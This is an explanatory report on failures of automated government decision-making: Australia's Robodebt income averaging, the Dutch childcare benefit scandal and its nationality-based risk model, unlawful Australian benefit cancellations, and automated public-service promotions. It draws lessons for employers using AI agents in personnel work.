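|---|---|---|
| Choosing files | About 20,000 a year, with the strongest signs of overpayment | 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years, with later years added |
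| Explaining the difference | An officer checked the file, then asked the person, then the employer | The person had to explain it online |
| Evidence of income | The person's own account, or detailed records from the employer | The employer's annual figure, unless the person disproved it |
| Averaging | Limited circumstances, often by agreement | Automatic if the person did not reply, did not explain the difference or agreed with the annual figure |
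| No reply | The officer could still ask the employer | A debt, and often a 10 percent penalty |

The government adopted the scheme in its May 2015 budget, in a package that it expected to save $1.7 billion over five years. (All sums in the Australian case are in Australian dollars.) Officers reviewing 20,000 files a year in the old way would have needed 43 years to get through 866,857. The savings therefore depended on keeping officers out of most cases.

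### Income averaging in an invented case

Suppose a warehouse worker earns $2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights. She then loses her job and spends the other 13 fortnights of the financial year on benefit, truthfully reporting zero earnings each fortnight. Her employer tells the tax office that it paid her $26,000 that year.

Suppose also that the benefit rules let a person earn $150 a fortnight freely and reduce the payment by 50 cents for every dollar above that. (These figures are simplified, and the real rules had more steps.) For any fortnight in which she earned more than $150 and reported nothing, the overpayment is

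overpayment = 0.5 × (income − 150)

Her income in the benefit fortnights was zero, so she owes nothing. The software, however, averages her income by dividing $26,000 by 26, which assigns her $1,000 in every fortnight, including those on benefit. The formula then gives 0.5 × 850, or $425 a fortnight, so she appears to owe $5,525 over 13 fortnights. With the 10 percent penalty, the department demands $6,077.50.

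The error comes from spreading her pay over the wrong period. If the employer had reported the dates she worked, the same software would have divided $26,000 by 13, assigned $2,000 to each fortnight of work and found no debt. But employers didn't have to report dates more precise than the financial year.

Averaging is reliable only for people with steady pay, which few people on benefits have. It would have worked for someone who earned $1,000 every fortnight all year and hid it while on benefit. ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts* reports that Peter Whiteford, a social policy professor who analysed official data for the Royal Commission, found that almost nobody with earnings had completely stable ones while Robodebt was running. Many people, like the warehouse worker, were also on benefit for only part of a year.

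The method also conflicted with the law. Under the Social Security Act 1991, a person's entitlement depended on what she earned in each fortnight, because Parliament wanted to support people in the weeks when they needed it. An officer who opened the warehouse worker's file would probably have seen when and why she claimed benefit, and a phone call could have answered any remaining questions.

### Why silence produced debts

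A person could end up with an averaged debt by following the letter's instructions exactly. The website displayed her employer's name and annual earnings for her to confirm. The warehouse worker would see $26,000, the correct total for her year, and click to agree, with no warning that the system would then spread the money over the fortnights when she had no job. By 27 January 2017, 99,404 people, or 76 percent of those who had gone through the online system, had debts based on averaged earnings.

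Many others never answered. Only about 40 percent of people had made contact in the 2015 pilots, so officials could have predicted that most debts would come from averaging. Letters went to addresses that were sometimes years old. The earnings went back as far as five years, but the department's website had told people to keep payslips for six months. Some employers had closed. Human Services deliberately left the compliance division's phone number off the letters to push people online. The debt notices didn't explain the sums, so nobody could check them.

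The penalty was a separate fault. The law allowed it only where a person had failed to report a change in income, so officials had to make a finding about that person's behaviour. The Royal Commission found no evidence that anyone had considered the grounds for the penalty. Officials left out a judgment the law required, as they would in some later Australian benefit cancellations.

Payroll offices face a similar choice when they recover overpaid wages. An AI agent could do what the compliance officers used to do, because it can read payslips and write to a former employer. But an employer could also repeat Robodebt without an averaging formula by instructing the agent to treat an unanswered email as agreement.

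### Five years of warnings

Lawyers at Social Services gave the first warning in late 2014, before the scheme began. They advised that officials had to look at actual fortnightly income, so averaging might be inconsistent with the legislation. In February 2015, Human Services passed on the advice to ministers that the law would have to change. But the officials who drafted the Cabinet proposal the next month left out averaging and wrote, falsely, that the department would keep assessing income the same way. The National Anti-Corruption Commission, in *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), found that Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled Social Services officers as they prepared the submission.

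In September 2016 the department began sending 20,000 notices a week, as many as officers had once reviewed in a year. Some people first heard of their debt from a debt collector. The Australian Council of Social Service, the main body for welfare charities, wrote to the minister that December about the false results, the penalty and the trouble people had finding old records. Newspapers reported that a young man had taken his own life.

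Human Services paused the online system in January 2017, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman opened an investigation. Social Services gave the Ombudsman a new in-house opinion supporting averaging. When he asked for earlier advice, officials handed over the 2014 opinion and told him, falsely, that the scheme had changed since then. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Serena Wilson, a senior official at Social Services, had intentionally misled him. It cleared the four other people it investigated, and referred nobody for prosecution because too little of the evidence was admissible in a criminal court.

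In April 2017 the Ombudsman reported that the system had many technical problems but raised debts that were accurate given the information available. Ministers then cited his report as proof that the scheme was lawful. In its 2023 response to the Royal Commission, the Australian Government acknowledged that most of the people affected were targeted after early 2017. One later version of the scheme alone accounted for 681,292 reviews.

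Meanwhile some people appealed to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed federal decisions. Its members set aside a number of debts because an average can't prove what somebody earned in a particular fortnight. If Human Services disagreed with such a ruling, it was supposed to refer it to Social Services, which could appeal to a higher level of the tribunal. Instead, Human Services corrected the files of the people who had won and went on averaging everybody else's earnings. It could do this quietly because the tribunal didn't publish its first-level decisions. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended publishing first-level social security decisions that contain significant legal conclusions.

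In August 2018 an outside law firm, Clayton Utz, concluded in a draft opinion that the method was unlawful. The Department of Social Services never asked for a final version.

Two people then challenged their debts in the Federal Court. In the first case, Masterton, government lawyers advised in March 2019 that averaging had no legal basis. Human Services recalculated the debt as zero in the hope of ending the case without a ruling, and asked the Solicitor-General, the government's senior barrister, for an opinion. In September 2019 he advised that averaged figures could not support a debt without further evidence. The government settled the second case, Amato, and the court declared that averaged income could not satisfy a decision-maker that a debt existed. On 19 November 2019 the minister announced that the government would stop raising debts from averaged income alone, five years after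 the first legal advice.

In the invented case of late proofs, the error in the city's date-comparing program was hidden because every file looked correct. Robodebt's error was visible to thousands of people, who knew what they had earned. But the department treated each successful challenge as a mistake in one file, so it kept settling with the people best placed to expose the rule.

### Refunds and compensation

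In May 2020 the government said it would refund every debt based wholly or partly on averaging. It returned $746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled another $1.751 billion. The government could undo these debts together because the same method had produced them all.

The harm robodebt caused was hard to put right. Some people went without food and some took their own lives, according to The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026). A class action settled in November 2020 led to payments of about $112 million in 2022. The lawyers reopened it on appeal in September 2024, and the Federal Court approved a new settlement with another $475 million in compensation on 23 June 2026, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) had valued the whole package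 at $548.5 million and given people until 6 March 2026 to register.

About 125,000 people registered for compensation, about a third of the number who received refunds. The average works out at $3,800 each. Payments should start before the end of 2026, according to the Department of Social Services' *Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt from tax*.

### What the software contributed in Australia

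In 2015, Human Services ran a version of the scheme in which staff handled the cases instead of software. When a person didn't respond, staff still relied on the employer's annual figure. A clerk applying the averaging rule by hand would have reached the same $5,525 for the warehouse worker. The false debts came from people's decisions to use that rule and to stop asking employers.

Software allowed Human Services to send 20,000 notices a week, which staff could never have done on top of their ordinary work. The system also sometimes deleted earnings that people had already declared, and it counted the same wages twice when the employer's name differed between the two sets of records. Nobody had tested the response screens on users before the launch. So many people needed help that Human Services had to bring in large numbers of short-term staff, which reduced the savings.

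Automation also removed the staff most likely to notice a recurring problem. An officer who phoned fifty recipients in a month would have heard much the same explanation from each of them. The 2015 staff did less of that work, but officials launched the online system without properly evaluating what those staff had found.

### Whole benefits reclaimed for small faults

The harm came about differently in the Netherlands, where officials made the final decision in every case the software selected. About 583,000 households were receiving childcare benefit when the national data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, published *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag* in July 2020. The benefits office, then part of the tax service, paid parents in advance and checked their claims later, so parents who had claimed too much had to repay money, sometimes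 covering a whole year or more.

Officials and judges read the law as requiring parents to return the entire benefit if they failed to meet a condition, even a minor one. This became known as the all-or-nothing approach. In an invented example, a mother has childcare costs of €12,000 a year. She receives €10,000 in benefit and has to pay the other €2,000 herself, but can prove only €1,800 of it. A proportionate reading would base her benefit on the €11,800 of costs she can prove, and she would repay about €167. Under the all-or-nothing approach, she would have to repay €10,000.

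Software had no part in that reading. In *Blind voor mens en recht* ("blind to people and law", 2024), a parliamentary inquiry by the Tweede Kamer, the lower house, blamed all three branches of the state. The cabinet proposed flawed laws and Parliament passed them, the benefits office acted unlawfully, and administrative judges ignored distressing cases they knew about. The law also made parents responsible for getting their data right, so an honest mistake could count as fraud. The inquiry found that this did the most harm to the people who most needed the state's help.

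The office also labelled some parents' debts as the result of "intent or gross negligence", which allowed it to refuse those parents a personal repayment plan. They then faced large debts without affordable instalments. During some periods the office applied the label to every debt above a certain amount. But a large debt was not in itself evidence of either, because under the all-or-nothing approach a parent could owe a large sum after losing one receipt.

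In October 2019 the Council of State, the highest court for these disputes, dropped the all-or-nothing reading and held that the office could reclaim part of a benefit. Until then officials had treated the decision as rule-bound when, as it turned out, the law left them a choice. This resembles fettering, though a computer did not cause it. The officials had a better excuse than an authority that refuses to listen, because the courts had told them for years that they had no choice.

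### Suspicion by nationality

Officials did use discretion when they decided whom to investigate. In 2013 the Dutch learned that a criminal group had brought people from Bulgaria to register at Dutch addresses and collected benefits in their names. That year the tax service set up a team to find people who organised fraud, and the team often investigated childcare providers and the parents who used them.

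In one 2014 case, the tax service found false claims for charitable deductions in the tax returns of between 120 and 150 people. The returns came from a single internet address, which investigators linked to a Ghanaian organisation in Amsterdam. They suspected that somebody was exploiting Ghanaians, rather than that the Ghanaians themselves were cheating. The benefits office nevertheless requested data on everyone with Ghanaian nationality who had recently applied for a benefit, including 6,047 applicants for childcare benefit. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens could not work out why a tip about 150 people had led to an inquiry into all of these applicants.

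Software made that search quick, but a person had to ask for it. Officials requested other lists in the same way. From 2013 they ran searches that counted applications by nationality to look for sudden increases. When a tip came in about a childcare provider, they drew up a table of the nationalities of the parents who used it. A group of staff met every two weeks to decide what to do about such cases. They had no fixed policy for this and relied mainly on their expertise and experience.

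This is street-level discretion as Lipsky described it, including the sorting of people into types. The evidence on its effects is mixed. The authority read the minutes of those meetings from March 2018 to April 2019 and found no sign that nationality had influenced the next steps. The office had kept no minutes before 2018, so that check did not cover the Ghanaian case or the other early cases. The authority still found that using nationality to look for organised fraud was unnecessary and discriminatory.

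### The Dutch risk model

From April 2013 to November 2019 the benefits office also ran a scoring model every month on new and changed applications for childcare and rent benefit. The model was trained on examples of correct and incorrect applications. It scored each new one between 0 and 1 using a few dozen indicators, such as the distance between the family's home and the nursery. Staff checked the highest-scoring applications by hand.

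One indicator recorded whether the applicant was Dutch. The tax service told the authority that it had used the indicator since 2013, and surviving records confirm its use from March 2016. The head of the benefits office said that not being Dutch raised the risk score but could not produce a high one by itself. The indicator was a poor substitute for the legal condition that foreign applicants have lawful residence, for which the model had no indicator. The office dropped the nationality indicator in October 2018 because it had stopped improving predictions. The authority ruled that using it had been unlawful and discriminatory, and Amnesty International called it racial profiling in 2021.

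Removing one indicator doesn't necessarily end a model's discriminatory effect. A later analysis found that another indicator, based on age and the citizen service number, also had one. The people the model selected were often single, on low incomes and not Dutch. The model may also have reproduced the habits of the staff who supplied its examples, but the published evidence is inconclusive.

How staff handled the selected applications is better documented. *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), the benefits office's study of its own past conduct, reported that the model had selected almost 93,000 applications and that staff then cut or stopped the benefit in 60 to 70 percent of cases. Staff could not see why the model had picked a file, and an unexplained warning might well make an official suspicious. The study therefore compared 1,200 of these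 files with 1,200 that had reached staff by another route, such as a rule that singled out large benefits.

It found no sign that staff treated the files selected by the model more harshly. They phoned people slightly more often about those files. When a parent didn't fully answer a request for documents, the law required the office to send a reminder before stopping the benefit. Staff often skipped this protection in both the model's files and the comparison group. Among the 600 childcare files the model had selected, 221 parents didn't answer fully, and staff sent reminders to 71 of them. In the comparison group, 197 parents didn't answer fully, and staff sent reminders to 14. In some cases the office sent the reminder and stopped the benefit on the same day. The law gave these officials no discretion to leave out the warning.

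Staff had some discretion over follow-up. They could mark a person so that every later application or change was checked manually, and their instructions didn't settle when to do so. They marked people in 233 of the 600 childcare files the model selected and in 186 of the comparison files. Few of these marks led to new requests for evidence, but the difference is the closest thing in the study to evidence that staff treated the model's selections more harshly.

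The government later recognised as victims 146 of 500 parents whose childcare files had reached the office through the model, and 145 of 500 parents in the comparison files. These counts exclude a group that the researchers had chosen because they were victims. Parents whose files came through the model were therefore at no greater risk than the others. The figures are not rates for all parents, since the researchers picked files by outcome.

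The study was also limited because the office was examining itself, although two outside professors checked the design and results. Nobody reassessed whether individual decisions were right. The comparison files had come to staff as suspicious or high-risk, so the study can't show how officials would have treated a family nobody had singled out. It also doesn't show that the model selected people fairly. A foreign parent whose score rose because of her nationality was more likely to face officials who would reclaim her whole benefit for a small fault. The severity of that treatment came from the law, the officials and the courts rather than the model.

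### How the Dutch scandal came out

In the study's 1,200 childcare files, parents filed 148 objections or requests for review, and the office accepted 97. As in Australia, officials could correct individual files without changing the general practice.

Outsiders noticed the pattern first. In 2017 the national ombudsman concluded that the benefits office had been disproportionately harsh. That April, somebody told the data protection authority that officials were keeping applicants' second nationalities in spreadsheets. The tax service replied in July that it held no such data and didn't select people by nationality. Two years later the head of the benefits office admitted that this answer had not been correct or complete. Nextens' *Fiscus werkte tegen in het onderzoek van de Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens* reports that Aleid Wolfsen, the authority's chair, said the tax service had misled the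 authority several times. Journalists at RTL and the newspaper Trouw also investigated the suspected ethnic profiling.

The office applied the law strictly until the end of 2019, more than two years after the ombudsman's findings. It stopped running the model in November 2019 because it needed the reviewing staff to deal with a backlog of objections and complaints. Managers abandoned the model for good in July 2020 because it didn't comply with data protection law. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee concluded that the way officials had run the benefit violated basic principles of the rule of law. The cabinet responded by expressing a "deep feeling of shame", according to the social affairs ministry's *Parlementaire enquête fraudebeleid en dienstverlening* (2024), and resigned in January 2021.

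The government started compensating parents in 2020, with a minimum of €30,000 for each parent it recognises as a victim. Of the more than 80,000 people the model had selected, about 5,500 had been recognised as victims, according to a January 2024 report. At the end of 2024 the government still hadn't decided whether to compensate people simply because the model had selected them. No single formula produced the Dutch debts, so most of the compensation work, unlike the Australian refunds, requires someone to reopen the parent's file.

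### Did automation remove discretion?

The common reading is partly right about Australia. Officials designed Robodebt to keep staff out of most cases, and people who could once have explained themselves to an officer had to use a website instead. But the officers had mainly been finding facts. Staff still worked on cases in the 2015 version, and this did not protect people once managers had told staff to accept the annual figure. Giving officers more discretion without restoring their inquiries would have left the warehouse worker with her debt.

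The reading fits the Dutch case badly, because people decided every application that the model selected. Some officials used their discretion to target people of a particular nationality or to mark a family for permanent checking. Officials also applied a ruinous rule, which judges had approved, because they believed they had no choice. A human decision at the end of an automated process may therefore not be enough, since Dutch parents had one and still lost whole benefits.

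Officials in both countries were under financial pressure to find debts. The Australian government had budgeted for $1.7 billion in savings before anyone knew how many real debts existed. The Tweede Kamer's inquiry found that Dutch agencies had to finance some of their work from the benefits they recovered, which encouraged them to look for fraud even where there wasn't any. An employer that justifies an AI agent by the overpayments it will recover gives its HR staff a similar reason not to look closely at the agent's mistakes.

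These two scandals can't show how often automated decisions go wrong, because people study them for their failures. The Dutch student grants office automated almost everything and, according to Bovens and Zouridis, served students better as a result. The inquiries can trace what caused each scandal, and the causes point to different remedies in an HR department. For the city's records technician, whose proof of service arrived four days late, an agent that phones the storage firm would do the checking that Australian officers once did. But if the city's lawyers misread "may accept late proof" as "must refuse", much as Dutch officials misread their own law, she would start on step 1 whether an agent or an officer handled her file.

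## The Australian benefit cancellations that skipped a required judgment

Before April 2022, Australian officials had to cut or cancel the benefit of an unemployed person who kept missing compulsory tasks without a reasonable excuse. Parliament then changed "must" to "may", which obliged officials to judge in each case whether cancelling the payment was the right response. For almost 27 months, they cancelled payments without making that judgment. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), the two agencies responsible did not update their software or procedures to match the new wording. The case is closer to personnel work than Robodebt is, because the missing step was an exercise of legal discretion rather than a check of the facts.

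### From "must" to "may"

The Targeted Compliance Framework, which began in July 2018, penalises people on benefits who don't do required tasks, such as applying for jobs and attending appointments. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) is responsible for the policy. Services Australia, the successor to the department that ran Robodebt, pays the benefits and decides on the penalties. Outside organisations called providers set most people's tasks and record when people don't do them.

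A person gets a demerit each time she fails to meet a requirement without a valid reason. After five demerits in six months, Services Australia assesses whether she is capable of meeting her requirements, and if she is, she enters the Penalty Zone. Her first failure there costs her one week's payment, and her second costs two weeks'. A third ends the payment, and she has to wait four weeks and apply again.

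Section 42AF(2) of the Social Security (Administration) Act 1999 gives the power to cancel to the Secretary, meaning the head of DEWR. Services Australia's officers exercised that power.

| | Before 8 April 2022 | From 8 April 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| First condition | The person has persistently failed to meet her obligations | The same |
| Second condition | She has not shown a reasonable excuse | The same |
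| Result | "the Secretary must, in accordance with that instrument, determine" the penalty | "the Secretary may determine" the penalty |
| What the officer judges | Whether the excuse is reasonable | Whether the excuse is reasonable and, if it isn't, whether the penalty is appropriate |

The government told Parliament that the new wording was for cases where a penalty would have "no practical effect" or would otherwise be the wrong response. Its example was a person who misses a morning appointment but attends later the same day. The Act doesn't list what an officer should consider, so the discretion is broad.

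### One cancellation, step by step

Suppose that in 2023 a man who already has two penalties oversleeps, misses a nine o'clock appointment and arrives at three. His provider records a failure, and his payment stops immediately because he is in the Penalty Zone. Outside it, he would have had five working days to explain first. A Services Australia officer talks to him and decides that oversleeping is not a reasonable excuse. Both the old and new laws require these steps.

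Under the new law, the officer then has to decide whether to cancel the recipient's benefit. He did attend that afternoon, and four weeks without the benefit would cost him at least $1,430 at 2025 rates, but he has already had two penalties. She could lawfully decide either way, as long as she considered his circumstances.

In practice, when she recorded the failure, the computer cancelled his payment at once. The Commonwealth Ombudsman describes a system in which a failure led to cancellation unless the officer accepted the excuse. An officer who thought the excuse weak but the penalty too harsh could apparently spare him only by recording an excuse she didn't believe. That would have broken the rules, like back-dating a form, even though the law gave her a proper way to be lenient.

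The Ombudsman found the cancellations unlawful because they left out the new discretion. Using a computer was not itself unlawful, since Australian social security law lets the Secretary use computer programs to make decisions, which then count as the Secretary's own. The Ombudsman's guide to automated decisions warns agencies against systems that constrain officials in using a discretion or lead them to overlook something the law requires them to consider, and he concluded that this system did both.

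### Why the officers didn't ask

The software doesn't fully explain the omission. The officers were already talking to the people concerned and could have considered whether the penalty was appropriate, but their procedures didn't tell them to. Both agencies told the Ombudsman they had understood the amendment as supporting existing practice, so they had planned no changes.

DEWR had wanted the amendment to give better legal support to an existing practice, in which officers sometimes accepted an excuse shortly after a cancellation and restored the payment. In April 2021 DEWR sent Services Australia a draft and said that it didn't want to change how anything operated. Services Australia asked for more detail about the removal of "must" and called it "critically important" to meet. After the meeting, DEWR wrote that it understood Services Australia had identified no effects on its work. The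 bill went to Parliament a month later. Services Australia could not show the Ombudsman any record of how it had reached its view of the amendment's effects.

DEWR's policy team and its lawyers also misunderstood each other. The policy team assumed that the lawyers knew how the software cancelled payments, and the lawyers assumed that the policy team understood what the new wording meant. DEWR later explained that the amendments were "never designed to support automation of decisions".

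### Who lost their payments

Officials and software made 985 of these cancellations, affecting 964 people, between 8 April 2022 and 4 July 2024. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's second report, *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), states that 46 percent of those affected were First Nations people, who made up 16 percent of the people using providers' services over roughly the same period. About a quarter of those affected had a recorded vulnerability such as mental illness, homelessness or poor literacy.

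The software cancelled payments the same way for every unexcused third failure, so the disparity must have arisen earlier, as people entered the Penalty Zone and received penalties there. All 964 people had a provider when they lost their payments, and providers' decisions were often wrong. Between April 2022 and July 2024, Services Australia investigated 18,170 failures that providers had reported in the Penalty Zone. It overturned 27 percent, or about 4,900, after talking to the person. The reasons included medical conditions (21 percent) and confusion about the requirement (21 percent), such as going to the right appointment on the wrong day. In 7 percent, there had been no failure.

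Officers therefore made a difference at the one point where their procedures told them to use judgment. But in the examples his staff reviewed, the Commonwealth Ombudsman found that the outcome depended most on how well people could explain their circumstances to an officer they had never spoken to. Providers' notes often had too little detail to help. Even an officer who asks good questions can miss a great deal if the person is afraid or speaks little English.

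Of the people assessed in mid-2024, 51 percent were not capable of meeting their requirements, but this second figure is weaker evidence against providers. Services Australia objected that these assessments don't overturn a provider's decision, and in 60 percent of the cases people had disclosed new information.

### Compensating for a judgment nobody made

DEWR chose to compensate only people whose payments would have continued if officers had used their discretion lawfully. Its reviewers therefore had to work out, as much as three years later, what an officer would have decided about people such as the man who overslept. The government could refund Robodebt's debts as a group, but no formula could determine the outcome of these decisions.

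Using its own records, DEWR first recommended compensation for 603 people. It asked the other 361 for more information, and 54 supplied it. By 1 December 2025 it had recommended compensation for 651 people and paid 604 of them a total of $872,963.80. The average payment was about $1,445, roughly four weeks' benefit. Anyone who had also paid late fees or borrowed money had to claim for that separately, and nobody had by that date.

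The Ombudsman called this approach unfair because it made people find old evidence after the agencies' error. DEWR's first letter didn't give useful details of when the cancellation had happened. He also argued that a cancellation was still unlawful even if officers might lawfully have cancelled the payment. DEWR's approach is partly logical, since compensation normally depends on loss, but it gave the agency the benefit of the doubt about a decision that its own process had skipped. The Ombudsman's first report had suggested considering large-scale remedies instead of relying only on case-by-case review.

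### Why quality checks missed the error

Both agencies had quality checks. DEWR reviewed demerits and providers' records, and tested new software releases against its business rules, the written description of what the system should do. Services Australia used a quality-checking system to assess whether legislation and policy supported each decision, and had a team that investigated serious harm to individuals.

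These checks were unlikely to find the error, because the people running them assumed that automatic cancellation was lawful. A reviewer who opened the file of the man who overslept would have seen a third failure, a rejected excuse and a cancelled payment, as she expected.

The same agencies did find ordinary programming faults. In April 2020 DEWR's IT staff noticed that the system was keeping some people in the Penalty Zone too long. That fault and a later similar one affected 1,165 people, more than the missing judgment did. Staff could recognise such faults because the software was departing from its business rules, whereas the unlawful cancellations followed those rules exactly. DEWR didn't release the fixes until August and September 2023, and they introduced another error that wrongly penalised 73 people.

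The Ombudsman's guide recommends testing a system from the legislation upward, retesting it after every modification, and monitoring its decisions throughout its life. When the law changed, nobody modified the system to match, so the retesting rule would not have prompted a test then. Someone needed to compare the new legal text with what the software did. The fixes that DEWR released in 2023 and 2024 dealt with other faults, and the Ombudsman could not be sure that DEWR's tests of new releases checked the software against the law.

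Services Australia's template letter to people who lost their payments said only that they had no reasonable excuse for missing a requirement, and mentioned the right to a review in small print. A reader could have disputed that finding, but would not have learned from the letter that an officer also had to consider whether the penalty was appropriate.

### Ten months from warning to pause

Outside lawyers noticed the problem in September 2023 while advising DEWR on something else. DEWR took almost six weeks to request formal advice and received a draft in March 2024. It stopped the cancellations on 4 July, and the lawyers finalised their advice in September.

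The Commonwealth Ombudsman was unsure whether DEWR should have stopped the cancellations in September 2023, when it knew only that there was a risk. He thought the draft advice settled the matter and that DEWR should have acted then. By waiting, it left job seekers to bear the risk that the cancellations were unlawful. A wrongly delayed penalty would have cost the government a few weeks' benefit, while a wrongful cancellation left someone already below the poverty line with no benefit for four weeks.

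DEWR did not inform the Ombudsman until late November 2024, almost five months after the pause. In February 2025 Services Australia was still sending letters warning people that their next failure might end their payments.

### The wider estimate and the return of penalties

The 964 people lost their payments under a single provision. Another provision, section 42AM, allows cancellation when someone whose payment is suspended doesn't reconnect with employment services within four weeks. In September 2024, DEWR found that the software was counting the four weeks from the wrong notice, which cut the time by two days. DEWR paused these cancellations as well.

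In September 2025 newspapers reported a much larger estimate by Economic Justice Australia, which represents community legal services specialising in social security. According to the news site The Point (2026), the group estimated that about 310,000 people had their payments unlawfully cancelled between 2020 and 2024. The Ombudsman acknowledged the concerns about section 42AM but did not investigate those cancellations, so the figure is an advocacy group's analysis, not an official finding.

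In December 2025 the government funded human decision-makers for penalties, who are to consider matters such as domestic violence and the risk of homelessness before cutting a payment, according to DEWR's *An update on the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025). In August 2026 DEWR's secretary, Simon Duggan, wrote in *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration* that he expected penalties under section 42AF(2) to resume in the first quarter of 2027. He had told a Senate committee that the work involved substantial changes to IT systems, procedures and staff training, the Shepparton News reported.

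Section 42AM cancellations resumed on 26 October 2026, along with suspensions for refusing work. The Australian Greens' *Employment services “punishment without trial” is back* (2026) criticised the plan when DEWR announced it. In October, DEWR began inviting more people to claim compensation, and it says that claims can cover non-financial loss. In 2022, Parliament required DEWR's secretary to issue a Digital Protections Framework, a set of safeguards for people dealing with automated services, but it was still a draft as of late October 2026.

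### A changed pay rule and an unchanged agent

An employer could make the same mistake with an AI agent. Suppose the invented city's pay rules say that HR "must refuse" proof of service that arrives after 30 days, and the city instructs its agent to put anyone whose proof is late on step 1. In January the city changes the rule to "may accept late proof for good cause", but nobody updates the instruction. The records technician's proof arrives in March, on day 34, and the agent puts her on step 1. A reviewer who checks her file against the agent's instructions would find no error.

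An agent can hold the old rule in more places than the Australian software did, such as its written instructions, a saved copy of the handbook, notes from earlier cases, or a payroll tool with no option for late proof. Someone who corrects one of these can easily miss the others.

An agent can also read the new rule, which fixed-rule software could not. If it looks up the current handbook and finds a conflict with its instructions, it could stop and tell an officer, follow the old instruction, or follow the handbook in some files and not in others. The Australian case can't show which is likely, because it involved no language model. An employer can at least tell the agent to report such conflicts and test whether it does.

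Copying the word "may" into the instructions would lead the agent to start deciding what counts as good cause, and the city would have automated that discretion without choosing to. Somebody has to decide whether late proofs now go to an officer and, if they do, give the agent a way to send them there.

DEWR and Services Australia have since agreed a protocol on who must consult whom when legislation changes, according to Duggan. A city could similarly list which agents apply each personnel rule and require anyone who amends a rule to notify the people who run those agents. The people notified could then withdraw an agent's permission to set pay steps in the affected cases, and let an officer decide those cases until they have tested the agent against the new text.

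## Automated personnel systems before AI agents

Services Australia, the agency that carried out those unlawful cancellations, had already automated one of its own personnel processes. In December 2020 it advertised jobs at two grades and had candidates assessed online instead of by a panel. Other employers had automated pay, leave, dismissal and the rating of teachers. Each of these systems took over work in which a person had once made a judgment. They scored people, compared records or passed orders from one program to the next, but none was an AI agent, and none could look up a policy or choose its own next step.

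### Promotions without a selection panel

Services Australia employs more than 34,000 people and often fills many positions at once. Staff panels normally sift applications and interview candidates, which is slow. In one recruitment round, the agency outsourced the selection to a recruitment specialist, according to the *Annual Report 2021–22* (2022) of the Merit Protection Commissioner, an independent official who reviews employment decisions in Australia's federal public service.

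About 18,000 people applied. They took psychometric tests, filled in questionnaires and recorded video answers, which the recruiter assessed with AI-assisted and automated techniques. Candidates had to reach a pass mark at each stage to continue. Their rating at the last stage determined whether they entered a pool of people suitable for promotion, and at which grade. From August 2021 the agency filled vacancies from the pools and promoted 747 public servants.

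The law requires agencies to promote on merit, which means comparing candidates' abilities with what the job genuinely requires. A panel can weigh one piece of evidence against another, and might overlook a poor questionnaire from a candidate whose referees describe ten years of good casework. In the new round, a candidate who failed an early stage was eliminated before anyone could consider the rest of her record. People still chose the tests and pass marks, but they made those choices once for all 18,000 applicants.

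Unsuccessful candidates had 14 days to apply to the Commissioner for a review if they were permanent public servants at the lower of the two grades or below and had sought the same promotion in the same location. A committee of three then compared the applicant with the person promoted, using references, written statements and sometimes interviews, and its decision bound the agency. The Commissioner received 279 applications about this round. Sixteen committees reviewed 115 promotions and overturned 11.

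The scheme was meant mainly to stop managers promoting friends and relatives, not to test software. A committee could decide only who was the better candidate, not whether the selection process was sound. The fault came to light because the Commissioner's office added up the results and found that committees had overturned 11 promotions from a single job advertisement. In earlier years they had overturned between one and four a year across the whole public service. The office raised this with Services Australia, which reviewed its process and changed it for later rounds.

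The surge also strained the Commissioner's office, where two people handled promotion reviews, largely by hand. Services Australia eventually paid for two more. Even so, 632 of the 747 promotions went unreviewed.

### Why neither 9.6 percent nor 1.5 percent is the error rate

Eleven promotions were overturned, which is 9.6 percent of the 115 that committees reviewed and 1.5 percent of the 747 that the agency made. The true share of wrong promotions could be below, between or above these two figures.

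The 115 were not a random sample. A promotion reached a committee only if an eligible colleague challenged it in time, and people with a strong case have more reason to do so. That would make 9.6 percent too high for the round as a whole. The 1.5 percent figure treats every unreviewed promotion as correct, but some employees may have stayed silent because they didn't know they could object. The Merit Protection Commissioner's *Annual Report 2023–24* (2024) describes a survey in which 78 percent of respondents had not heard of the Commissioner or the right to a review. Only a quarter of the almost 10,000 people invited replied, so the 78 percent is also a rough figure.

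Committees also compared the promoted person only with the colleagues who had asked for a review. Suppose 40 public servants are turned down for a job and two of them ask for a review. The committee may rightly prefer the promoted person to those two, even if one of the other 38 was a better candidate. Applicants from outside the public service had no right to a review, so no committee would have seen any excellent outsiders the software rejected. The hiring-test study by Hoffman and colleagues had a similar gap.

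Some of the 11 may not have been mistakes. The Merit Protection Commissioner (2025) explains that a committee judges merit on the day it meets and accepts new evidence. A candidate who has spent months acting in a higher grade since the tests can therefore overtake a colleague who was rightly ahead of her then.

Committees reviewed 154 promotions from outside the Services Australia round in 2021–22 and overturned one. Only challenged promotions reached a committee in either group, but the overturn rate in the Services Australia round was about 15 times higher, which is unlikely to be due to chance. The figures for later years, starting with those from the Merit Protection Commissioner (2023), allow a similar comparison.

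| Year | Services Australia: overturned | All other reviews: overturned |
|---|---|---|
| 2021–22 | 11 of 115 (9.6 percent), this round only | 1 of 154 (0.6 percent) |
| 2022–23 | 5 of 30 (17 percent) | 6 of 168 (3.6 percent) |
| 2023–24 | 15 of 199 (7.5 percent) | 5 of 366 (1.4 percent) |
| 2024–25 | 9 of 155 (5.8 percent) | 2 of 200 (1.0 percent) |

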